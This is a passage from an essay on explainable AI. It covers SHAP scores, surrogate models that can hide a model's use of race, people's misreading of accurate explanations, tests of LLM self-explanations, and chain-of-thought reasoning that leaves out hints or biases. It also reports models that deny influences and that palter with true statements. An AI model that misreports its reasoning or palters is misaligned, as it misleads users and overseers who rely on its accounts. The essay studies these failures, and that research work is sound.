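Huang and Marques-Silva have since helped to narrow the criticism. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), which they wrote with a colleague, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) both attribute the problem to v(S), the rule for valuing a set of known inputs, rather than to Shapley's method of division. One replacement rule gives a set the value 1 if its inputs guarantee the decision and 0 if they don't. Under that rule, the refused applicant's loan type and payment record score 1/2 each and the guarantor scores 0. The new scores are at least as hard to compute exactly as the old ones, but small changes to the SHAP tool remove some of the known problems with almost no loss of speed.

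But the replacement doesn't help answer the what-if question about the two models. It gives the same scores for model A and a stricter model that outputs 1 only at (1, 0). In both models, neither input alone guarantees the output of 1 and the two together do, so each input scores 1/2. If both inputs flip, model A outputs 1 and the stricter model outputs 0. Better scores can exclude irrelevant inputs, but two numbers can't show a model's output for every combination of inputs.

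Readers can also mistake a correct score, which describes the model, for a fact about the world. Suppose a clinic's model estimates patients' body weight by subtracting the weight of their clothes from the reading on the scale, and that clothing weight is statistically unrelated to body weight. The model still needs the clothing weight to correct the reading, so it gets a score. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists Shapley values, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations among the methods that give importance to suppressors. That is a fault if the user wants to know what is associated with body weight, but an explanation of what the model uses should include the clothes.

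Different methods answer different questions, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong. In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) say we should expect LIME and SHAP to give different explanations even when both are faithful, because they rest on different assumptions. They warn that a company can pick whichever explanation suits it, much as a bank can pick among true counterfactuals.

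### Surrogates that agree with a model for other reasons

A surrogate model avoids the problem of reading scores, because anyone can put new inputs into it and get an answer, but the original model might give a different one. Developers usually judge a surrogate by its fidelity, here meaning the share of cases where its output matches the original's. The term causes confusion because other researchers, such as Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, use the word to mean faithfulness.

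A surrogate can have perfect fidelity to a model's outputs while using different inputs. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal in the data. The model outputs 1 when x₂ is at least 0, and the surrogate outputs 1 when x₁ is at least 0, so they agree on every case in the data.

Suppose all the applicants from one ethnic group live in one district and nobody else lives there. A lender's model refuses them because of their ethnicity, and a surrogate imitates it with the rule "refuse everyone from that district". The rule matches every decision in the lender's data. An applicant who sees the rule may move, expecting the lender to approve the next application, but the model will refuse that one too.

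Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested whether people would trust surrogates like this. They used records of about 32,000 defendants whom American state courts had released on bail, with 37 facts about each. First they asked 47 law students which facts a model should and shouldn't use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students found race and gender the most objectionable, and earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court the most acceptable. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but not the two most acceptable facts, and three surrogates that imitated it.

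In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of the surrogates, and were asked whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Match with the model's outputs | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
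| Surrogate with none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with only jail terms and missed court dates | 98.2% | 88% |

With about ten students in each group, a single answer could move a percentage by ten points, so the exact figures mean little. But the gap between the students who saw race and gender and those who didn't is too wide to attribute to chance. In their written comments, the students also pointed to race and gender as the main reason for their answers. All of them had been told that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, but they evidently still drew conclusions about what the model used.

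The most trusted surrogate explained the model's outputs using jail terms and missed court dates, neither of which the model used. It predicted those outputs correctly 98.2% of the time but was wrong about which factors produced them. Its makers could truthfully advertise the 98.2%, and a judge who heard that figure would probably assume the explanation was about as accurate.

### Why matching outputs is not enough

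Matching outputs is a weaker kind of truth than faithfulness because fidelity tests cover only cases like those in the data. If two inputs always go together, we can't tell from the data which one the model uses. A what-if question often changes one but not the other. For example, the applicant might move to a new district, but their ethnicity would stay the same. A surrogate would answer all these questions correctly if it matched the model on every possible input, including unseen combinations.

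Some researchers think that two networks with the same output for every input should receive identical attributions, however differently they work inside. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* describes this principle, which is called *implementation invariance*. It is reasonable for an applicant, who can only change the inputs, but an engineer who wants to repair part of a network would still need to know how the network works inside. A surrogate that matches the model only on past data is not enough for either of them.

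A high average match can also hide errors concentrated in one group. Lakkaraju and Bastani tested their surrogates on a quarter of the records, roughly 8,000 defendants. With a 98.2% match, the most trusted surrogate was wrong about some 144 of them. If most of those belonged to one small group, the surrogate could be nearly useless for that group. Some philosophers defend simplified models as useful falsehoods, but that defense would not apply to a group the model didn't help.

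Later work has found the same loose connection between outputs and reasons where nobody set out to deceive anyone. *Signal or noise?* reports on neural networks that read electrocardiograms, the traces of a heart's electrical activity. The researchers trained networks on the same data for the same task and varied only the random numbers used in training. The networks all performed well, but their heat maps of what mattered in each trace correlated with each other at only 0.52 on average. Even for recognizing a normal heart rhythm, where few parts of the trace should matter, the average was 0.57. Each map might describe its own network accurately, but it would be an unreliable guide for a doctor to what matters in the heartbeat, since an equally good network could highlight something else.

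*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of inputs by importance can be faithful, stable and complete when the inputs are correlated and equally good models use them differently. Suppose income and savings rise together, and one accurate model relies mostly on income while another relies mostly on savings. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and savings first for the other. A stable ranking must be the same for both models, and a complete ranking must put one of the two inputs ahead. A lender that retrains its model every month could therefore send the same applicant two different rankings, both faithful, even if its decision and the model's accuracy stayed the same. The lender could avoid this by reporting a tie between income and savings, but then the applicant would not learn which one the current model relies on.

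The surest way to expose a surrogate like the one in the bail study is to ask about the inputs it leaves out. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave the six remaining students an interactive tool that could show how the model treated defendants of different races and genders, and only one of the six trusted the model. That is a very small sample, but the tool let them ask the right question. An auditor can go further by inventing two defendants who differ only in race and running the model on both. This works less well for combinations that never occur in the data, such as an applicant from a district where nobody of their ethnicity lives. The output will still correctly show which input the model uses, but nothing in the model's training would make its output for such a person sensible.

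## What people read into accurate explanations of AI systems

The surrogate models in the bail study gave the law students wrong information about which inputs mattered, but people can also draw wrong conclusions from an explanation that contains no errors. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people in Britain, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. They used two kinds of model simple enough to read directly: a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of yes/no questions, and a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. Because the researchers could see how each model worked, they could make sure that every explanation was accurate.

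The models used measurements such as blood glucose and body mass index (BMI) to predict whether someone had a high risk of a chronic disease. Each participant saw four explanations, each for a different patient and disease:

- feature importance, a bar chart of how much the model relied on each measurement overall;
- a decision surface, a map of how one patient's result would change if two measurements varied and the rest stayed the same;
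- a counterfactual, which gave the smallest change in two measurements that would have flipped the patient's result;
- the whole model, as a tree diagram or as an equation with its weights.

Participants then judged two statements about each explanation as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other, for which the right answer was always "cannot infer". For example, people who saw a counterfactual about BMI and glucose had to say whether these were the most influential of the seven measurements for that patient. They couldn't infer this from the counterfactual, because the smallest change that flips a result need not involve the most influential measurements.

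| Explanation | Right about what it settled | Right about what it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Whole model | 50% | about 27% |

The paper reports the 39% directly, and the other three figures in the last column are calculated from the coefficients of its statistical model. Random guessing among the three answers would have been right 33% of the time, so participants did worse than chance on three of the four open statements. They were also poor at judging when to answer "cannot infer". They chose it an average of 1.875 times in eight questions, which works out to roughly 28% of the open statements and 19% of those the explanation settled.

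Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people found easiest to understand were also the most misleading. The comparison between the decision surface and the counterfactual supports this well, because participants who saw the decision tree judged the same open statement about BMI and glucose for both explanations. The rest of the evidence is weaker. People found the whole model hardest to understand, yet they did barely better on its open statement than on the decision surface's. Participants who understood more of what the explanations settled were also not significantly better or worse at noticing what the explanations left open.

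The scoring for the whole model is also debatable. One of its open statements was that blood pressure had the most impact on a patient's result. A reader with the complete decision tree could try every change and make a reasonable case for an answer, though the answer would depend on how they measured impact. The scoring for feature importance doesn't have this problem, because the chart shows how large a role a measurement plays but not its direction, so nobody could tell from it whether a higher BMI would raise the predicted risk.

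Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. On statements that the explanations settled, they were right 64% of the time and their confidence averaged 72.4. On statements that the explanations left open, they were right less than 30% of the time, but their confidence still averaged 66.7. People who judged the settled statements correctly were more confident than those who got them wrong. On the open statements, people who misread the explanation were more confident than those who didn't, although this difference was significant only for feature importance and the whole model.

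Part of that reversal may arise because people who feel unsure naturally pick "cannot infer". But the least confident quarter of participants chose it 1.95 times in eight, only slightly more often than average. The gap between 66.7 and less than 30% shows overconfidence even without the reversal.

### From one decision to the whole model

People also mistake an explanation of one decision for an explanation of the whole model. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, studied this with people who had no technical training. Participants acted as private lenders on a crowdfunding site. They saw a table of 16 loan requests with a model's prediction of whether each borrower would default, and shading that showed the Shapley value of each input.

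A Shapley value is local, meaning it applies to one case. In model A from the previous section, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, the first input scores +0.25 in the case (1, 0) but −0.25 in the case (1, 1), even though its value is 1 in both. Someone who had seen only the first case would expect the wrong sign in the second.

The lending model combined 100 decision trees, so the effect of one input could depend on the others. Participants generalized from the cases they saw, which is a reasonable way to learn and would have worked if the model had simply added up points. But they saw at most 16 of the 384 kinds of applicant that the model's seven inputs allowed. Expertise does not solve the problem, since even machine learning specialists have difficulty interpreting charts of Shapley values, according to Chromik's *Making SHAP Rap*.

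Interviews with nine people who had applied for credit cards show how such mistakes arise. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) gave them three accurate explanations of one applicant's score and asked them to reason aloud. The explanations were a set of Shapley values, a counterfactual, and a set of curves showing how the score would change if one input varied and the others stayed the same.

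- Four people took an input's negative Shapley value to show which way the applicant should change it.
- Seven assumed that the inputs in the counterfactual were the most important ones.
- All nine ranked the inputs by the shape or steepness of their curves.

A feature's Shapley value does not show how steeply the score changes with that feature, though steepness seems a natural guide to importance. In a model that adds up points, an applicant whose debt is exactly average gets a Shapley value of zero for debt, no matter how steeply the score would fall with more debt.

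The researchers call such explanations leaky. A leaky explanation hides the details of how it was produced, but readers need those details to go beyond what it displays. Interviewees rarely noticed that anything was missing, and they made up a plausible assumption and carried on.

Seeing all three explanations side by side did not reliably help. One participant ranked the inputs by their curves, found that the Shapley values seemed to agree, and took this as proof that the curves could show importance. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, describes a similar habit among students, who use arguments called "knowledge shields" to protect an oversimplified understanding from correction.

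### Reading purposes into a mechanism

People explain one another's behaviour in terms of beliefs and goals, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty", and they do the same with software. If a translation system keeps translating "doctor" with a masculine word, users may say that it believes all doctors are men. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* examines how this habit can make an accurate explanation misleading.

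Its main example is software that classifies a text in two steps. A selector highlights some of the words, and a predictor then classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers have generally accepted the highlights as faithful because the predictor provably receives no other input. But users tend to assume that the selector picked out the relevant words and that the predictor classified the text by their meaning.

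Neither assumption has to be true. In one invented example, a film review calls a documentary about Iran interesting but says the reviewer was disappointed by its short length. The selector might reach a negative verdict because of the word "Iran" and then highlight "disappointed", having learned nothing about film except that this word leads the predictor to the same verdict. A user would see a sensible reason for the verdict and miss the prejudice behind it. The selector could also use the highlights as a code, for instance by marking words near the beginning of a text for one verdict and words near the end for the other.

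To see whether such a code was possible in practice, the researchers trained a separate program to predict a system's verdicts from the positions of the highlights, without the words. For one system that classified film reviews, the program was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't prove the system itself used the positions. Reviewers may put praise and criticism in different places.

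To fix this, the paper proposes changing the order of the steps. The system would first classify the whole text, then select words that support the verdict, and finally check that those words lead to the same verdict. Users could then correctly interpret the highlights as evidence for a decision the system had already made.

### From the model to the world

A reader who understands a model correctly can still draw a false conclusion about the world. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, distinguish the question "why did the system deny me credit" from the question "why am I not credit-worthy". A lender's model might count a recent change of address against applicants because people who move frequently default more often. The change of address would then be a cause of the refusal, even if moving does not make the applicant less able to repay. Martens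 and colleagues say that even data scientists experienced in causal inference have trouble separating the two questions.

This difference can matter a great deal in medicine. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk. The rule described a true pattern in the data. In slides from a talk, the computer scientist Rich Caruana (2017) explains that people with asthma often sought care sooner, and that hospitals considered them at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. Because this treatment worked, fewer of them died.

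Some invented figures show how asthma can be dangerous and still go with a lower death rate.

| | Patients with asthma | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share who get intensive treatment | 95% | 10% |
| Death rate with intensive treatment | 8% | 5% |
| Death rate without it | 20% | 12% |
| Overall death rate | 8.6% | 11.3% |

Patients with asthma do worse than other patients under either treatment, but they do better overall because nearly all of them get the more effective one. A model that doesn't know who got which treatment will correctly predict a lower risk for them. If a hospital then used the model to decide whom to send home, the death rate for asthma patients without intensive treatment would be 20%, not 8.6%.

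The same prediction can be right for one purpose and dangerous for another. A later pneumonia model also gave a lower risk to patients with a history of heart disease or chest pain. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls this model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die if hospitals carry on as they are, whereas a doctor wants to know what will happen to a particular patient if the hospital does something different.

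Still, the asthma rule helped the researchers notice the problem, because they could read it and knew that asthma is dangerous. The most accurate models in the original project were neural networks, which had probably learned the same pattern. The team decided that the networks were too risky for real patients because nobody could check what else they had learned. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a newer kind of readable model matched the accuracy of the best of those networks. The danger of being misled is greater for readers who don't already know the right answer, and they are the people most likely to need an explanation.

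### Office plants and salaries

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether explanations of a model change what people believe about causes in the world. They asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Of the nine factors participants considered, some, such as an advanced degree, plausibly raise pay. Others, such as renting a penthouse, are more likely to result from high pay, and a few, such as owning an office plant, seem unrelated to it.

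One group only answered questions about the factors. Another was also told that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group received the same prediction with a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they expected people with each factor to earn more, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire it in the hope of a higher salary.

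People who saw the counterfactuals recommended action more strongly than either of the other groups did (p < .001 for both). But their expectations of how well the factors predict salary were not significantly higher than those of the group that saw only the system's prediction (p = .36). So the counterfactuals seem to have changed people's views about what Tom should do without changing their views about who earns more. The effect was fairly small, explaining about 3% of the variation in answers. It was not significant for the degree or the employment sector, which people were already inclined to recommend.

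In their second experiment, Tešić and Hahn gave half of the 271 participants a note. In the counterfactual group, the note said that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations described these correlations, not what causes higher salaries. Counterfactuals again led to stronger recommendations among people who didn't get the note, but recommendations were significantly weaker among those who did (p = .01), at about the level of the groups that saw a prediction but no explanation. *EUCA* (2021), a design guide for explainable AI, recommends a similar warning that changing an important input may not change the real-world outcome.

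The note may have worked partly because it revealed what the researchers were looking for. Participants read it on a page of its own and saw it again before answering the questions. The counterfactuals raise a similar worry, since people might reasonably wonder why a survey would mention an office plant if it made no difference. Outside an experiment, a single line at the bottom of a letter would probably have less effect. In the second experiment, people who saw only the prediction, without an explanation or a note, were also readier to recommend action than people who had heard nothing about an AI system (p = .02), although the first experiment had found no such difference.

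### Why the mistake feels like understanding

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people overestimate how well they understand everyday devices and natural phenomena. When participants had to explain how something worked, or apply what they knew, they lowered their ratings of their own understanding. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. It is stronger for knowledge of how things work than for knowledge of facts, procedures or the plots of films.

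Chromik and colleagues list four likely causes from that research:

- people overestimate how well they will remember what they have seen;
- they mistake knowing the names of the parts for knowing how the parts work together;
- they can't easily tell what a complete explanation would contain;
- they get little practice in explaining complicated things.

The middle two fit AI explanations especially well. Someone who reads that a model uses income, debt and age can name all its parts and may feel they know how it decides. A person who has forgotten a capital city knows what kind of fact is missing, but a person looking at a chart of feature importance has no such sign that anything is missing. That would help explain why so few of Xuan's participants chose "cannot infer".

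Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion among their lenders, first with 40 people they observed and then with 107 who took part online. People rated how well they understood the model, took a test of that understanding, and then rated it again. Their ratings fell after the test. The drop could also reflect embarrassment at a hard test, but it shows that people did not hold their first rating firmly.

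An explanation can also become more satisfying without becoming any better. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Skolnick Weisberg and colleagues, including Keil, gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, such as the finding that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The bad explanations mostly restated the finding. Half of the explanations, good and bad, also mentioned brain areas, which added nothing to the reasoning. Mentioning the brain made the bad explanations more satisfying to ordinary adults and to students on a neuroscience course, but not to experts.

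Later studies repeated the result and narrowed down its cause. Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found in 2015 that irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more appealing by itself, and that adding pictures of brains did not strengthen the effect. In 2016, Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor found that people also preferred explanations in other sciences when they included irrelevant information from a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of something biological. So people may like these explanations because they seem to reach a deeper level, and technical details about an AI system could give the same impression.

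In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), the philosopher J. D. Trout used research on such biases to argue that the feeling of having understood something is poor evidence that an explanation is good. Overconfidence can make a bad theory feel as illuminating as a good one, and so can hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one could have predicted it.

Biases can produce a feeling of understanding, but that doesn't show the feeling is usually wrong. Eyesight is subject to illusions too, and people are right to rely on it. The feeling is reliable to the extent that it accompanies actual understanding, and Xuan's confidence ratings suggest that this depends on the question. Confident people were more often right about what an explanation settled, but confidence was no guide to accuracy about what it left open, and sometimes the more confident people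 were more often wrong. Trout's conclusion therefore seems too strong as a claim about all understanding, but it does apply to people's sense of where an explanation stops.

### Explanations from chatbots

Chatbots can put almost any explanation into fluent, confident language. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that this encourages the illusion of understanding, because people who feel that an issue is already clear are less likely to check it elsewhere. In an experiment reported in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people saw charts that explained an AI system's decisions, with or without text by a language model. With the text, they rated both their understanding and their trust in the system higher. The text may well have helped them, but the ratings of understanding measure how well people thought they understood. The lenders in Chromik's study also rated their understanding highly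 until they were tested.

People's trust can also grow without them feeling that they understand much. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) compared chatbot answers about data when the answers came with the code behind them, with citations to the analysis, or with neither.

| Answer came with | Perceived reliability | Reported understanding of the system |
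|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Code | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| Citations | 2.60 | 2.40 |

Showing code more than doubled the reliability rating, while the rise in reported understanding was not statistically significant. The higher rating may be sensible, since the code lets experts check the answer, but people who can't read the code can't tell whether it supports the answer they got.

Chatbots might also help people see what an explanation leaves out. In their earlier study, Xuan and colleagues doubted that listing an explanation's limits would be enough, and suggested adding a second explanation to cover what the first omits. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) developed that idea. The interviews for *Explanation Navigator* showed that pairing explanations wasn't enough either. When a chatbot answered a question with a more suitable explanation,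 people often kept their mistaken reading of the first one because nothing indicated that it was wrong.

Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that first explains why the explanation shown can't answer a question, and then supplies one that can. They tested it on 316 people, who saw either Shapley values or curves for a credit application. Some had only the explanation and a short note about what it showed. Others could also question a chatbot that only pointed out the explanation's limits, and the rest could question the full chatbot. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The correct answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table gives the share of those six that people got right.

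| Help before the test | Shapley values | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that states the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that states the limits and adds a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People did better with a chatbot on the four questions that the explanation did answer. With Shapley values, accuracy on those questions rose from 67.6% without a chatbot to 80.4% with the full version. This suggests that people had not merely learned to say "cannot tell" because the chatbots kept saying it, since that should have made them less accurate on these questions.

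People with a chatbot spent about 50% longer on the study than people with no help and had to ask it at least ten questions, so the comparison between them is less reliable than it looks. The two chatbot groups took nearly the same time, so the extra benefit of the added explanation is easier to trust. No group had a chatbot that added an explanation without stating the limits, so the only evidence that this works poorly comes from the nine interviews.

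People's ratings barely reflected the improvement. Those who had used the full chatbot were more than twice as good at recognizing what the explanation couldn't tell them, but they did not find the explanation significantly easier to understand than people who had received no help. With Shapley values, people who had been told only about the explanation's limits rated the same explanation as less detailed than people with no help did. A company that chose explanations by customer satisfaction might therefore drop the warning that made its customers better informed.

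## Testing explanations by what they let others predict

Ratings measure how people feel about an explanation. To test whether people can use it, researchers usually give them the explanation and ask what the system will decide about a different input. Success at this is called simulatability. A true explanation can still fail the test, because the reader has to be able to apply it to a new case. This fits the view that understanding a cause means being able to answer what-if questions about it.

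The 65-year-old's loan can show how to score an explanation. In the invented scoring model, the applicant was 7 points short of approval. Suppose a reader knows that the bank refused the loan and must predict its decision on four altered versions of the application. The reader predicts another refusal unless the explanation names the factor that changed.

| What changes | Bank's decision | No explanation | "Your debt" | "Your age and debt" | "Your address" |
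|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70,000 less debt | Approve | Refuse | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| Seven years younger | Approve | Refuse | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| $20,000 more income | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| New address | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| Correct predictions | | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The simulatability gain is the reader's accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it. A reader who already does well has little room to improve, so the gain can also be divided by the largest gain possible:

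normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The debt explanation, which is true but leaves out age, scores (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. An explanation that names both factors scores 1, and the false explanation about the address scores −0.5. But a reader who already suspected that age mattered would get three answers right without any explanation. If the debt explanation persuaded this reader that only debt counted, they would get the first row right and the second wrong. They would still have three right answers, so the same true explanation would score zero.

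The score also depends on which alterations the test includes. A false explanation can score well if the factor it names always changes together with the real one, as the district did with ethnicity in the surrogate example. Readers may also predict badly from a true explanation if they lack some other fact. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, retell a case in which a model's explanation for ranking a hummingbird as heavier than a pea is that the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1. The reader must then predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation doesn't help unless the reader knows what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill.

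### Eighteen models explain their own answers

A self-explanation is a language model's explanation, in ordinary sentences, of its own answer. Mayne and colleagues tested self-explanations from 18 models in the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered two-choice questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would soon leave, or which group a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash.

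Five language models, including four of the 18, acted as predictors. Each received the original question, the model's answer and an altered question. It then predicted the model's answer to the altered question, once without the explanation and once with it. For six of the seven datasets, the altered question came from a real record that differed in at most two features. This avoided the impossible cases that an earlier method had produced, such as a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause after 40. The test used 7,000 pairs of questions.

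| Model explaining itself | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

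Explanations from all 18 models helped the predictors on average, with normalized gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. Very small models did worst, but gains showed no clear trend with size among the commercial models. The subject mattered more, with an average normalized gain of 42.8% for questions about diabetes and only 6.0% for the car dilemmas, where explanations from some models made the predictors less accurate.

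A positive gain doesn't prove that a model knows why it gave an answer, because any sensible explanation might make predictors less likely to wrongly expect the answer to change. Without an explanation, predictors expected a different answer in 17% to 39% of the cases where the model gave the same answer again. With one, they made this mistake in 12% to 20%.

To check, Mayne's team replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. For the top GPT-5 models, the normalized gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and in the other families it fell by between 1.7 and 3.0 percentage points. Models therefore seem to supply something about themselves that an outsider can't. But about nine-tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from a different model, so most of it is weak evidence of self-knowledge. (A borrowed explanation may still be true, since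 models with similar training may decide in similar ways.)

All five predictors were software. The two strongest improved by about 5 percentage points, and the other three by 11 or 12. Nobody has shown that a loan applicant would improve as much as either group.

### False or only incomplete

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. This happened about 15% of the time for the smallest Qwen model, 13% for the smallest Gemma model, and roughly 7% for the leading models of early 2026. These figures may overstate the harm, because they include cases in which the predictors would have been wrong anyway. A few of the errors come from models that answer the same question differently when asked again. Even a predictor that always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would have reached a normalized gain of only 77.8%, but the actual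 gain was 35.6%.

The test does not distinguish false explanations from true ones that leave something out, since either can lead a predictor to the wrong answer. Mayne and colleagues give examples of both kinds but do not count how many misleading explanations belong to each.

Their example of omission comes from a task based on 1994 census data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman earned more than $50,000, and called her executive job the dominant factor. When the record changed to a Black, divorced woman with the same job, the model predicted that she earned less. The explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. The job may well have strongly influenced both predictions, so the explanation could be true but incomplete. Because race and marital status changed together, the example doesn't show which of them affected the prediction.

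Their example of a false explanation may be only incomplete. A car with failed brakes could carry on into a barrier, killing the four men in the car, or swerve, killing four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on, explaining that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. Both choices spared the women, so the principle can't be the whole explanation. But GPT-5.2 might still have given the principle some weight, with a preference for sparing women overriding it in the second case.

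To separate the two, a researcher could do more runs, first changing only the factor that the explanation names and then changing only factors that it leaves out. If the answer changes in the first set, the named factor is a cause. If it changes in the second, the explanation has omitted a cause. A named factor that makes no difference by itself could still be a cause if another factor would produce the same answer without it, as when lightning and an arsonist both set a forest alight.

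In the income task, all five predictors were more likely to be wrong when the altered record had a different education level or occupation. Changing race, sex or age made little difference to how often they were wrong, so the misleading explanations don't seem to have been mainly hiding prejudice.

### Reasoning that leaves out the deciding factor

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Each step can be sound even when the reasoning leaves out the factor that settled the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed this by planting hints that pushed models towards a particular answer and checking whether the hints appeared in the reasoning. The same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues corrupted the reasoning to see whether the answer changed.

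*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) repeated the hint test on three small models. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, another put the answer in the question's metadata, and a third marked it with black squares. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning did not mention the hint at least 80% of the time.

They deny that this makes the reasoning false. A short text can't describe everything that happens inside a large network, so it may leave out the hint and still report other real influences. They offer three kinds of evidence.

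One test replaced the written reasoning with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer in more than 20% of the cases that had failed the hint test, and in one setting in 60%. Where the answer changed, the model had been relying on what it wrote. A second test, which made a model unlearn single steps of its reasoning, often changed the answer too.

Next, they had the models answer each question many times. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned it rose to nearly 90% for one Gemma model, but stayed below 50% for the other two. With the metadata and black squares, extra attempts made little difference. Even a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its responses would have an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 (1 − 0.87¹⁶), and a user normally reads only one. The software that judged whether a response mentioned the hint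 was also unreliable, with a precision of 36%.

The third test is the most informative. Let x be the question and x_h the same question with the hint, and let c and c_h be the reasoning that the model writes for each. If p(x, c) is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after seeing x and c, then

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The indirect effect measures how the model's answer changes when it reads the original question together with reasoning it wrote when given the hint. With the professor's hint, this reasoning made all three models more likely to choose the hinted answer, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

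The reasoning therefore helped to produce the answer, but it still isn't safe to rely on. A reader who sees an argument for answer C doesn't learn that the model might have argued for B if the professor had preferred B. Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving this out doesn't make the explanation false, but their evidence doesn't show that the omission is harmless.

Models also fail to mention influences that nobody planted as hints. Arcuschin and colleagues, whose loan example involved religion, used software to propose which factors to vary between paired applications. They reported a factor if it changed decisions significantly and the model cited it in its reasoning for at most 30% of the decisions that flipped. To test this method, they secretly instructed a model to favour certain applicants, and the method detected 85% of these planted biases.

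Researchers tested seven models on hiring, lending and university admissions. In hiring, five of the seven favoured women, usually without saying so. In lending, Gemma 3 27B approved applications written in a formal tone 4.4 percentage points more often than informal ones. The tone probably made no difference for most applicants. But someone rejected because their letter was informal could read several sound paragraphs about income and debt without learning that a more formal letter might have been enough to get the loan.

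A model can also mention a factor and still be dishonest about it. Grok 4.1 Fast discussed applicants' backgrounds far more than the other models did, and in lending cases it often called them irrelevant. The method counts such a denial as a mention, so it could miss a model that wrongly denied an influence.

### Paltering by language models

Like human negotiators, models can palter, or mislead with true statements. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model did this when acting as a shop assistant. The model was describing products, not its own decisions, so the results are only indirect evidence about how models explain themselves.

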